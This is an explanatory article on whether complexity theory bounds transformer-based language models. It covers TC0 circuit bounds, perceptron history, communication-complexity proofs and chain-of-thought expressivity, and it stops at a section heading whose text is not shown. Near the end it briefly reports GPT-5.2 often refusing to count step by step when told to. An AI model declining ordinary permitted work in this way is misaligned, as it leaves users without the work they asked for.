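# Whether complexity theory and neural network limits bound what prediction-based AI systems can do

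## What is the argument that prediction-trained systems are limited?

Large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, first learn by predicting how a text continues. Some computer scientists argue that a system built around such a network has limits that no amount of data or hardware will remove. Most of the theorems they use come from complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or circuitry a problem requires, and learning theory, which studies what a procedure can infer from examples. Another argument uses only elementary probability. Much of the dispute is over whether theorems about a network also apply to the larger systems people build around it.

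### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes step by step. Suppose the input is "The capital of France is". The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from the same and earlier positions into each vector, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. A feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule picks one, presumably "Paris".

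Each run of the network, called a single pass or forward pass, produces one new token. The surrounding program appends the token to the input and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. If the model generates intermediate working before its answer, called a chain of thought, that working also becomes part of the input.

Designers fix a model's number of layers in advance. A model with 80 layers puts a five-word question and a five-hundred-page document through the same 80 layers. The longer document gets more arithmetic, because attention compares more pairs of positions, but it gets no more consecutive stages. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single pass through the layers can apply a fixed sequence of operations, but has no general way to run a search in which each result determines the next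 operation and the search stops only when some condition holds. The number of operations in such a search is not known beforehand. In a treasure hunt, for example, each clue gives the location of the next, and nobody knows at the start how many there are. Intermediate tokens get around this limit by letting the model record its progress and continue from there in the next pass.

Training sets the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network's layers. The procedure hides the next token in a stretch of real text, compares the network's prediction with the actual token, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Developers repeat this over a large part of the text on the internet. They usually train the network further afterwards, and often add tools such as web search or a program interpreter. The term "prediction-based system" covers any AI system whose core is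 a network first trained to predict the next token, with or without these additions.

### How complexity theory measures difficulty

Complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the size *n* of the input. Big-O notation describes this growth, ignoring constant factors. Comparing every pair of names on a list of *n* names takes about *n*²/2 comparisons, which is O(*n*²), so a list twice as long takes about four times as many. Exponential growth is much faster. When *n* = 50, *n*² is 2,500 and 2ⁿ is about a quadrillion.

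The class P holds the yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size *n*. One example is whether any name occurs twice on a list. NP holds the problems whose "yes" answers someone can check in polynomial time, such as whether some round trip through a given set of cities is shorter than 5,000 kilometres. Finding such a trip may take very long, but anyone can add up the distances of a proposed one. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are equal is the most famous open question in the field, and most researchers expect they are not. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Finding the shortest round trip is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method finds it exactly in all cases.

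The phrase "in all cases" matters because statements of this kind normally concern the worst case, the input of a given size that requires the most computation. The average case can be quite different. For example, a simple version of the sorting method quicksort that always splits a list around its first item takes about *n*² steps on a list of *n* items already in order, but only about *n* log *n* on a typical shuffled one.

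For transformers, the most useful measure is circuit depth. A circuit is a network of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Checking that 1,024 switches are all on takes ten layers of AND gates if each gate has two inputs, but only one layer if a gate can have any number of inputs. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that circuit depth suits transformers better than older classifications of grammars and automata do, because a transformer is also a stack of a fixed number of stages, each of which computes in parallel.

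### Five versions of the argument

The most mathematical version of the argument concerns how much computation goes into each token. A single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps and can't solve a problem that needs more. A theorem makes this precise by placing a single pass inside TC0, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates may take majority votes. Varin and Vishal Sikka's 2025 case against AI agents also starts from a limit on the computation behind each token.

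Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* brought a strong version of the argument to a wide audience in January 2025, with the summary that some problems "will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs". These problems are compositional, which means that the answer requires combining the answers to smaller questions. For example, to give the birth date of Chopin's father, one must first work out who the father was. The article also contains a weaker version, which is that for any given system, some compositional task is too complex for it to solve. This version allows that a larger model could solve that task. Binghui Peng, who worked on the proofs, described the limit this way, saying that a larger model can solve harder problems but that still harder ones will be beyond it. A limit of this sort does not show that transformers cannot solve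 compositional problems in general, just as the limit of an eight-digit calculator does not show that it cannot multiply.

A second version of the argument concerns the training objective. On this view, a network trained to match text learns to produce what looks like reasoning in familiar cases but cannot reason through unfamiliar ones. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI, who tested models on multiplication and logic puzzles, told Quanta Magazine that a model that fails on larger puzzles than it trained on is "mimicking something that it has seen". No theorem supports this interpretation of the experiments, and better experiments could overturn it.

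Other researchers offer impossibility proofs. Some conclude that no feasible procedure can acquire human-level ability from examples, and others conclude that every language model must sometimes produce falsehoods. These proofs do not depend on the number of layers in a network, so adding layers would not get around them.

A simpler argument is that errors accumulate. If each step of a task has the same independent chance of a mistake, and mistakes are never corrected, the chance of completing the task without one falls exponentially with the number of steps. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued on this basis that systems that generate one token at a time will inevitably go wrong.

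A final version of the argument relies on the difficulty of the problems themselves. Many practical problems, including some in scheduling and routing, are NP-hard. If P and NP differ, no computer can solve all large cases of these problems exactly in reasonable time, and AI systems of any design would face the same limit as people. This is the most secure of the five versions but also the least specific, because it gives no reason to think that a prediction-based system does worse than anything else.

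### Four questions behind them

These versions concern different questions, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another. Adding two long numbers is a useful example of how they differ.

A network can express a function if some setting of its weights computes it. Limited depth does not prevent a network from expressing addition. Engineers have long known that circuits of fixed depth can add numbers of any length, provided each gate can take many inputs.

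Whether training finds such a setting is a question of learnability, and the answer can depend on details that a theorem about expressive power does not cover. Quanta Magazine reports an experiment by Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and his colleagues, who trained transformers on numbers of up to 20 digits and then tested them on adding 100-digit numbers. An ordinary model got about 3% right, while a model given extra information about each digit's position got 98%.

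A trained network can also be limited by how reliably it performs on the inputs it receives in practice. A score of 98% is impressive on numbers five times longer than those in training, but a 2% error rate would be unacceptable in a bank.

A system that includes the network may be able to do more than the network can alone. If the program around the model passes the two numbers to a calculator, for example, the model only needs to copy them correctly.

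If no setting of the weights computes a function in a single pass, then no training will produce a network that does. But even if such a setting exists, training may not find it. Haotian Ye, who helped to prove that chain of thought widens the range of problems a transformer can solve, cautioned in Quanta Magazine that his result does not show that real models will solve them, since that depends on training. A proof about the single pass also does not settle what a system can do unless the system gets only one pass, with no tools and no second attempt. That was a fair description of some early uses of language models, but anyone who applies the argument to a current system has to show that it still holds.

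### An early case: the limits of the perceptron

Researchers had a similar dispute over the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort patterns. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced it in 1958, and Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, set out to establish what such machines could and could not compute. A perceptron, as they defined it, runs a set of simple yes-or-no tests on a figure, multiplies each result by a weight, adds the weighted results, and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold.

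The standard illustration is the function XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single threshold unit receives the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ directly and outputs 1 when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is positive, and 0 otherwise. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives the short proof that no choice of *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* makes this unit compute XOR. The unit must output 0 for (0,0), so *b* ≤ 0. It must output 1 for (1,0) and (0,1), so *w*₁ + *b* > 0 and *w*₂ + *b* > 0. Adding these two gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, and therefore *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > −*b* ≥ 0. So the unit also outputs 1 for (1,1), where XOR is 0.

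Two such units can feed their outputs to a third. The first outputs 1 when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0.5, which makes it an OR. The second outputs 1 when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1.5, which makes it an AND. The third subtracts the AND output from the OR output and outputs 1 when the difference exceeds 0.5.

| Inputs | OR unit | AND unit | Difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
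| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem still holds for each of the three units. None of them can compute XOR alone, but the network they form can. So a theorem about a part doesn't necessarily apply to a combination of such parts.

Combining parts does not always help. Minsky and Papert's perceptron combines many tests in a weighted sum, and their main results show that it is still limited. For example, they proved that if each test depends only on a region of some fixed diameter, no perceptron can correctly decide for every figure whether it is connected, that is, all in one piece.

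A figure made of three long parallel bars shows why. At the left end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one, and another link does the same at the right end. The figure is connected only when one link goes up and the other goes down. When both links go up, the bottom bar is separate, so the sum must be at or below the threshold. Moving either link down alone connects the figure, so it must raise the sum above the threshold. The bars are much longer than any test's region, so no test can detect both moves, and moving both links down adds the two increases. The sum is then above the threshold and the perceptron outputs "connected", even though the top bar is now separate. This is the same proof as for XOR, with the two links as inputs.

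Minsky and Papert extended the result to tests that may depend on points anywhere in the picture, as long as each test depends on a limited number of them. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron that recognises connectedness needs tests that each depend on many hundreds of points. The book also describes a very simple machine that can recognise connectedness by working in sequence, moving about the grid and keeping only two locations in memory. Connectedness is therefore difficult for a certain kind of parallel computation, but a loop with a little memory removes the difficulty.

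Rosenblatt's supporters could cite a theorem that his training rule eventually finds correct weights whenever such weights exist. Minsky and Papert replied that trying every possible setting in turn would find them too. The search time is what matters, and in some cases they could show that it grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture.

They expected deeper networks to be limited too, but they had no proof. They knew that one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can always recode the input to support any required mapping, as *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) notes. Still, they judged the extension to many layers "sterile", and in a 1971 report they wrote that machines with a hidden layer of threshold units could probably do little more than simple perceptrons. That guess turned out to be wrong. By 1986 David Rumelhart and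 his colleagues were training multilayer networks and called the pessimism misplaced, and every language model today descends from that work.

People still disagree about how much the book harmed the field. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, records the usual story that the book dampened enthusiasm for neural networks, along with Minsky and Papert's 1988 reply that the work had already slowed for lack of new results. Papert (1988) was more self-critical in an essay from the same year. He wrote that people had taken the book as proof that the neural network approach to the mind was dead, when it had demonstrated "something much less than this", namely serious limitations of networks with one layer.

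## What can a transformer compute in a single pass?

The perceptron theorems do not apply to transformers, which have many layers and combine their inputs differently. Complexity theorists have proved a different limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. The proof relies on the fixed number of layers and a mild assumption about the model's arithmetic.

In a simple cup game, a ball is hidden under one of five cups in a row, and someone swaps the cups *n* times, two at a time. The task is to find the ball's final position from the list of swaps. Suppose the ball starts at position 2 and the swaps are 2 with 4, 1 with 4, 3 with 5, and 1 with 5. The ball moves to 4, then to 1, stays there during the third swap, and ends at 5. A person can solve this by tracking the ball one swap at a time. A network that answers in a single pass has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot add a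 layer for each swap.

### From attention to threshold gates

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a TC0 circuit can simulate a single pass of any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided that every number in the transformer has at most *c* log *n* bits and the functions inside each layer need very little memory to compute. Here *n* is the number of input tokens and *c* is a constant.

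The proof replaces each piece of the network with gates. A value of *c* log *n* bits has only 2^(*c* log *n*) = *n*^*c* possible settings (using base-2 logarithms). So a table with *n*^*c* rows can store any function of that value, and a circuit of depth three can implement the table. NOT gates supply the negated bits, an AND gate for each row detects whether the input matches that row, and an OR gate for each output bit combines the AND gates for the rows where that bit is 1.

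For each position, attention computes a weighted average of the vectors at all positions. It scores every position in the input for relevance, divides each score by the total to get a weight, and adds up the vectors multiplied by their weights. Each score depends on only two short vectors, so the circuit can look it up in a table, and it can hold a separate table for each of the *n*² pairs of positions and use them all at once. But the sums run over *n* numbers, which have far too many possible combinations of values for a table of polynomial size.

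Threshold gates let a circuit count and add at a fixed depth. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least *k* of its inputs are 1, and a majority vote is the special case where *k* is just over half the number of inputs. To count the ones among *n* bits, a circuit can use *n* threshold gates side by side, one for each *k* from 1 to *n*, and the count is the largest *k* whose gate outputs 1. To add *n* longer numbers, it counts the ones in each column and then combines the column totals, still at a fixed depth. AND, OR and NOT gates alone are not enough, because circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size provably cannot use them to take a majority vote, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note.

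One layer of the network takes depth 9 + 2*s*, where *s* is the depth needed to add *n* numbers. The scores, the weighting and the feed-forward step take depth three each, and two sums take depth *s* each. Converting the tokens to vectors at the start adds three more, so a network with *L* layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2*s*)*L*. The input length *n* does not appear in this formula, so a longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

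A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so the theorem concerns a family of circuits, one for each length *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a program with very little memory can print every circuit in the family. This condition is called uniformity. Without it, someone could build the answers into the choice of circuits, and some problems that no algorithm can solve would count as easy.

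### Does the precision matter?

*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that a transformer stays in TC0 even when the number of bits of precision grows as any fixed power of *n*, so the TC0 bound does not come from coarse rounding.

Real hardware is more limited, because its numbers have a fixed size, such as 16 bits, whatever the input length. Taken literally, this makes the network weaker. To average evenly over *n* tokens, a network must give each a weight of 1/*n*, and for large enough *n* that weight rounds to zero. With constant precision, a single pass can compute only what is in AC0, the class with no threshold gates. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied models with fixed floating-point formats and no information about token positions. Such a model can recognise that a text contains exactly five *a*'s but not that it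 contains more *a*'s than *b*'s.

These results apply only once inputs are long enough for the rounding to matter. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) gives a bound of about 67 million tokens for the usual 16-bit format, but only about 2,000 for an 8-bit format. The logarithmic assumption therefore better describes a model that does its attention arithmetic in 16 bits, at least for any text it is likely to receive.

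### Problems that probably lie outside TC0

TC0 includes more than its definition suggests. Besides addition, it covers multiplying and dividing long numbers, multiplying *n* numbers together, and checking that brackets match. If the vectors can grow with the input, transformers can compute everything in TC0, so the bound is essentially tight.

The cup game probably lies outside it when there are five or more cups. With two cups, the order of the swaps doesn't matter. The ball has changed places if the number of swaps is odd, and a threshold circuit can count them. With three or four cups the order matters, but the problem still breaks down into a fixed number of counting stages. That breakdown isn't possible with five cups. Composing permutations (rearrangements) of five objects is complete for NC1, the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits whose gates have two inputs and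 whose depth grows with log *n*. "Complete" means that the problem is in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 reduces to it. Tracking only the ball is no easier than tracking every cup, because a circuit can run the ball problem for all five starting positions at once and so find where every cup went.

NC1 contains TC0, and most researchers believe that it is strictly larger, but nobody has proved it. If the two classes were equal, a TC0 circuit could solve the cup game for any number of swaps. Other negative results depend on similar conjectures:

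| Problem | Complete for | Outside TC0 unless |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the ball after *n* swaps of five cups | NC1 | TC0 = NC1 |
| Deciding whether a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR 1 is true | NC1 | TC0 = NC1 |
| Deciding whether a path joins two points of a network | L | TC0 = L |
| The same, with one-way links | NL | TC0 = NL |
| Computing the output of any given circuit | P | TC0 = P |
| Deciding whether any values make a logical formula true | NP | TC0 = NP |

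L is the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to log *n*, and NL is to L roughly what NP is to P. Each class in the table contains the ones above it, so the conditions become safer to assume towards the bottom. It would be astonishing if TC0 equalled NP, but no one has ruled it out. One limit needs no conjecture, because Merrill and Sabharwal's paper on logic proves that a single pass cannot compute the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones. The permanent counts the ways to assign *n* workers to *n* jobs they can do, which is a much harder problem than following a ball.

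A problem in the table can also have easier special cases. Multiplication, for example, evaluates one particular circuit and lies inside TC0, although circuit evaluation in general is complete for P. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) used conditional results like those in the table to explain why language models had failed at logic puzzles and at multiplying long numbers, pointing out that multiplication is a case of circuit evaluation. Because multiplication is in TC0, its difficulty for language models must have some other explanation, such as what they learn in training.

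### Bounds that need no conjecture

The same paper by Peng and colleagues proves a theorem that relies on no unproved assumption but covers only one layer of attention. The theorem concerns the task of composing two functions. For example, a prompt lists the mothers of *n* people, then the professions of *n* people, followed by a question about the profession of John's mother.

The proof uses communication complexity, which measures how many bits people must exchange to compute something when each has part of the input. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier has the question. Attention takes a weighted average, so Faye's tokens affect the output of each attention head (one of several attention steps that run in parallel) only through a sum of weighted vectors and a sum of weights. With *H* heads, *d* numbers in each vector and *p* bits in each number,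 *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits are enough for Faye to send Xavier everything the layer extracts from her list.

Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen, and the proof puts no limit on how much she sends. But Faye cannot hear Grace, so Faye's message has to convey the profession of everyone Xavier might need to look up. With *n* people and *n* possible professions, there are *n*^*n* possible lists, and it takes *n* log *n* bits to tell them apart. If Faye's message, which has *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits, is shorter than that, at least two different lists produce the same message. Those lists give at least one person different professions, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier cannot know which is right.

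A layer with 96 heads, each producing 128 numbers of 16 bits, can pass on about 198,000 bits, so the theorem takes effect when each list has about 14,400 entries. At twice that length, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18% on random lists. Prompts can be that long, but language models in serious use have more than one layer, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the result no longer holds with more layers. A second layer can look up Helen after the first has found her name.

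Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the approach to any fixed number of layers. Their task chains *L* functions, each taking the previous one's result as its input. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order. Because attention in chatbots covers only earlier text, the model processes each function's description without access to the later text that determines which of the function's values matters. Chen, Peng and Wu proved that *L* layers cannot solve the task when *Hdp* is at most *n* raised to the power 2^(−4*L*).

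That exponent shrinks very quickly. For two layers it is 1/256, so the theorem applies only if the prompt has at least (*Hdp*)^256 tokens. With the heads and vectors of the earlier example, that number has more than 1,300 digits. Failures may well begin at much shorter prompt lengths, but the theorem does not prove this. Chen and colleagues also showed that *L* + 1 layers can solve the same task with a small network. The result matters mainly for theory. It proves, without relying on any conjecture, that an extra layer can make an enormous difference.

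Chen and colleagues explain why stronger results are scarce. A comparable bound for transformers whose tokens can attend in both directions would imply a breakthrough on threshold circuits, where progress has been slow for decades. Their own proof avoids this obstacle only because tokens in their model cannot attend to later ones.

### What a fixed depth can do on real inputs

All the TC0 results concern inputs of unlimited length. A real model has a limited context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 as an example. Only finitely many inputs fit in such a window, so in principle a large enough lookup table could answer them all, and membership in TC0 does not by itself rule out solving any problem at those lengths. In practice, the limit depends on how many layers a problem needs at a given length.

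A network can solve the cup game in surprisingly few rounds by combining the swaps in pairs instead of following the ball. In the example above, the first two swaps together take whatever is at position 2 to position 1, and the last two take whatever is at position 1 to position 5. Combining these results shows that all four swaps take the ball from 2 to 5. Each round halves the number of rearrangements left, so four swaps need two rounds and 1,024 swaps need ten.

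Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that transformers can carry out this procedure. Their result covers every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with fixed memory can recognise by reading left to right. The cup game qualifies because the machine only has to remember one of five positions. An input of length *n* needs at most 4⌈log *n*⌉ + 5 layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so 29 layers are enough for 64 swaps and 77 for about 262,000. (The figures in the paper's introduction differ somewhat from the formula's.) With the right weights, an 80-layer model could therefore follow the ball through more swaps than would fit in a 256,000-token window.

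Making a transformer wider is a poor substitute for making it deeper. If the depth stays fixed, the transformer remains in TC0 even when its width grows as any fixed power of *n*.

The researchers then checked whether training finds such solutions. They trained transformers of different depths and widths on 100 million sequences of permutations of five objects, each up to 1,024 permutations long, and measured how far into a sequence each network stayed at least 95% accurate. The best networks at each depth closely followed the predicted pattern, although doubling the length took about 4.8 more layers rather than the four in the formula. On the fitted line, a 24-layer network stays accurate for about 300 permutations. Doubling the width of six-layer networks added only about seven permutations.

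This is good evidence that networks with the required depth can learn the computation as well as express it. But these networks were trained only on this task, and their training data included the correct running result after every permutation. A language model trained on ordinary text has neither advantage, so the experiment does not show that such a model would learn to track the cups.

Finding a path through a network of points works by a similar kind of doubling. There is a path of at most eight links from *A* to *B* if some point *C* can be reached from *A* in at most four links, and *B* can be reached from *C* in at most four. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that 18 + 2⌈log *n*⌉ layers are enough for *n* points. By their calculation, a 32-layer network could handle 128 points and an 80-layer one 2.1 billion. But the construction also requires *n*³ blank tokens as working space, which is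 over two million for 128 points. A window of 256,000 tokens has room for only 63 points, for which 30 layers are enough. The construction also uses some attention heads that can look ahead at later tokens, unlike those in an ordinary chatbot.

Transformers whose depth grows logarithmically with input length *n* still cannot solve some P-complete problems, including circuit evaluation, unless every problem in P can be solved by polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows only as a power of log *n*. These problems appear to need steps that must be done in order and cannot be combined in pairs.

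### Do state-space models escape the limit?

State-space models, an alternative to transformers, read tokens in order and update a fixed-size list of numbers, called the state, with each token. The state seems well suited to the cup game because it could record where the ball is, but Merrill and Sabharwal speculated in 2022 that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would face similar limits. They called this the parallelism tradeoff.

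The suggestion is right for many state-space models. In a common design, the layer updates each number in its state at every token by multiplying it by a factor and adding another number, both of which depend only on the layer's input. If *h* is one number in the state, the update at step *t* is *h*ₜ = *a*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ. If *h* starts at zero, its value after three tokens is *h*₃ = *b*₃ + *a*₃*b*₂ + *a*₃*a*₂*b*₁. A longer input produces more terms and longer products, but Chiang shows that a threshold circuit can add or multiply *n* numbers at a fixed depth. So a fixed stack of these layers also stays in TC0, given similar limits on precision. These models also have the problem of John's mother. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) uses the same communication argument to show that a single state-space layer must be wide to compose functions over large domains.

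A different update rule can avoid the TC0 bound. If each token can rearrange the numbers in the state, a swap of two cups becomes a swap of two entries, and one layer can track the ball through any number of swaps. Older recurrent networks can also track the ball, because they apply a nonlinear function to the state at every step, but they generally have to process tokens one after another, which makes them slow to train on long texts.

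## What changes when the model writes out its steps?

The TC0 theorem covers a single pass, but a model writing a chain of thought makes a new pass for every token. Within a pass, results move only upwards from layer to layer. Writing a token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, where the next pass can use it. An 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore carry out up to 80,000 stages of computation in sequence.

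### Solving the cup game one swap at a time

The extra stages are enough to solve the cup game. If the five cups are labeled A to E and the ball starts under B at position 2, the model can write the whole arrangement after each swap.

| Swap | Arrangement, positions 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 2 with 4 | A D C B E |
| 1 with 4 | B D C A E |
| 3 with 5 | B D E A C |
| 1 with 5 | C D E A B |

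The ball is still under B, so it ends at position 5, as before. Each line depends only on the line above it and one swap. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements and ten possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every case. A feed-forward step of fixed size can store that table. The model also has to find the right swap, which attention can do by matching the number of tokens written so far against each swap's place in the list. The same network therefore works whether the list has ten swaps or ten thousand.

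Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that this method works for every regular language. After reading *n* tokens, their transformer writes *n* + 1 more, which record the state after each input token and then the answer.

### What each length of chain allows

How much a chain adds to what the model can compute depends on how its length grows with the input length *n*. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results, which rest on different assumptions about attention. Softmax attention, the ordinary kind, gives every position some weight. Average-hard attention is an idealised version that divides all the weight equally among the positions tied for the highest score.

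| Tokens written | Problems the model can solve | Attention | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Softmax or average-hard | Proportional to log *n* |
| Proportional to log *n* | Only problems in TC0 | Softmax | Proportional to log *n* |
| Proportional to *n* | Only problems solvable in about *n*² steps | Average-hard | Proportional to log *n* |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P | Average-hard | Proportional to log *n* |
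| Unlimited | Everything that any computer can solve | Average-hard | Unlimited |

A logarithmic chain adds so little because a circuit of fixed depth can test every possible chain at once. If the model has five tokens to choose from, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, chains of ten tokens. In general, the number of chains of logarithmic length is at most a fixed power of *n*. For each chain, copies of the single-pass circuit can check in parallel that every token is the one the network would write next. Only one chain passes all its checks, and the circuit takes the answer from the end of that chain.

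Adding logarithmically many layers lets a model solve the cup game by combining swaps in pairs, but writing logarithmically many tokens does not, unless TC0 equals NC1. A layer passes on a whole vector for every position in the text, while a token passes on only about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 130,000 entries.

A linear chain, whose length *t* is proportional to the input length *n*, cannot solve a problem that needs *n*³ steps. Reading *n* tokens and writing *t* more takes *n* + *t* passes, each of which compares one position with at most *n* + *t* others. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total work is about (*n* + *t*)². For a linear chain, this is proportional to *n*².

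Transformers that write out polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. A chain of that length can run any polynomial-time algorithm, and an ordinary computer can simulate the chain in polynomial time. These problems include formula evaluation, path-finding and circuit evaluation, which a single pass probably cannot do in general. Polynomial-length chains still cannot solve NP-hard problems unless P equals NP.

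### How one token can stand for one step of a computer

The results for long chains rely on simulating a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any algorithm. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of internal states. At each step, a fixed rule maps the current state and the symbol under the head to a new state, a symbol to write and a direction to move the head.

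Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer writes one token for each of these steps. The token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. No token contains the whole tape, so the network has to work out which symbol is under the head. Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and the first three tokens record "write X, move right", "write Y, move right" and "write Z, move left". The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is at cell 1. The machine last visited that cell at its second step, when it wrote Y, so the head now reads Y. One attention step adds up the moves, another finds the latest visit to the same cell, and a feed-forward step applies the rule.

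The adding is complicated by the fact that attention computes averages. The average move is the head's position divided by four at the fourth token and by nine at the ninth. Cell 3 therefore appears as 3/4 in one place and 3/9 in the other, and a direct comparison would miss the match. This can be solved by pairing each average with 1 divided by the same number, giving (3/4, 1/4) and (3/9, 1/9), and then rescaling both pairs to the same length. Both point in the direction (3, 1), so they become identical. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step already present in transformers, can do this.

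The construction departs from the standard design by using average-hard attention, not letting a position attend to itself, and applying the rescaling to selected parts of a vector. The idealised attention does not seem essential, since Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that softmax attention with logarithmic precision can also simulate any Turing machine.

### How many tokens does a problem need?

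Long chains take a lot of computation and time. Every new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the total work grows with the square of the length, and the passes have to run one after another. It would help to know when a shorter chain could do the same job.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum lengths for the chain of thought in a simplified transformer, where each attention head selects a single position. To determine whether a string of *n* bits contains an even number of ones, a problem called parity, the chain's length must grow at least in proportion to *n*.

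The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads focus on them, which leaves most of the other bits with little influence. If the chain grows more slowly than the input, fixing a few more bits is enough to determine every token in the chain, including the answer, while a large share of the input can still vary. A few fixed bits can settle some questions, such as whether all the bits are ones, since a single zero makes the answer no. They cannot settle parity, because changing any one bit changes the answer.

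Parity is a special case of the cup game. If each 1 in the input is a swap of positions 1 and 2, and each 0 is a swap of positions 3 and 4, a ball that starts at position 1 ends there exactly when the number of ones is even. So in this model, no chain for the cup game can be much shorter than one token per swap.

To compute the middle digits of a product, a model also needs a chain whose length is at least proportional to the number of digits. The school method of multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps, but Amiri and colleagues found a chain of about *n* log *n* tokens. They trained small transformers on binary numbers of up to 16 digits. The networks succeeded at every length with this chain but failed to generalise without it. Parity and multiplication are both in TC0, so the need for a chain in practice probably comes from training, which rarely finds functions whose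 output is so sensitive to every input digit.

The content of the tokens also matters. Some models can write filler, such as a row of dots, which gives them more passes but records no results. The simplified transformer cannot compute parity even with polynomially many dots. In training runs on strings of up to 500 bits, networks still succeeded when their chains gave the running parity only at every third bit, while dots helped much less.

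Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, start from a different bottleneck. Cut the text at any point. In their model, which they call a bounded attention prefix oracle or BAPO, the part after the cut receives only a fixed number of bits summarising the part before it, plus a fixed number of earlier tokens that attention selects. Under this restriction, three problems need chains at least proportional to the size of the input:

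- deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros
- deciding whether two numbers on a list, added to the last one, give a multiple of some fixed number
- deciding whether a path joins two points of a network.

The proof constructs two inputs that have different correct answers but produce the same summary and the same selected tokens at every step of the chain. The model therefore writes the same chain for both and gets at least one wrong.

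Some problems need far fewer tokens. If each entry of a list points to another entry, following *k* pointers takes *k* tokens, however long the list is. Similarly, to answer the question about the profession of John's mother, the model writes "Helen", then looks up her profession and writes it.

The two simplified models give different results for parity. The hard-attention model needs a chain of thought whose length grows linearly with the input, but a BAPO needs none, because a single bit can carry the running parity across any split of the input. In another respect, BAPOs are weaker than real softmax attention, which can in principle count ones and zeros in a single pass. So these theorems give lower bounds for particular abstractions, and only experiments can show how closely trained models follow them.

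Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, commercial models since overtaken by newer ones, on inputs of size 5 to 101. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the harder tasks quickly fell to the level of guessing. With reasoning, it was nearly always right, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to the size of the input. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on two of the tasks at size 101, and got only about three quarters of the larger majority problems right. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number on a list, the models did well without reasoning.

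A model may use more tokens than it needs, so the growth alone does not establish the minimum. The researchers therefore told GPT-5.2, with its internal reasoning off, to use a fixed number of words. With 50 or 100 words, its accuracy fell on larger inputs. But 200 words were enough for nearly perfect scores on the matching and path problems at size 101, which suggests that its usual reasoning was much longer than necessary. On the majority problem, it often refused to count step by step or immediately gave a wrong total. A suitable chain of steps existed and the model could probably have followed it, but the prompt did not get it to.

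### One long chain or many short ones?

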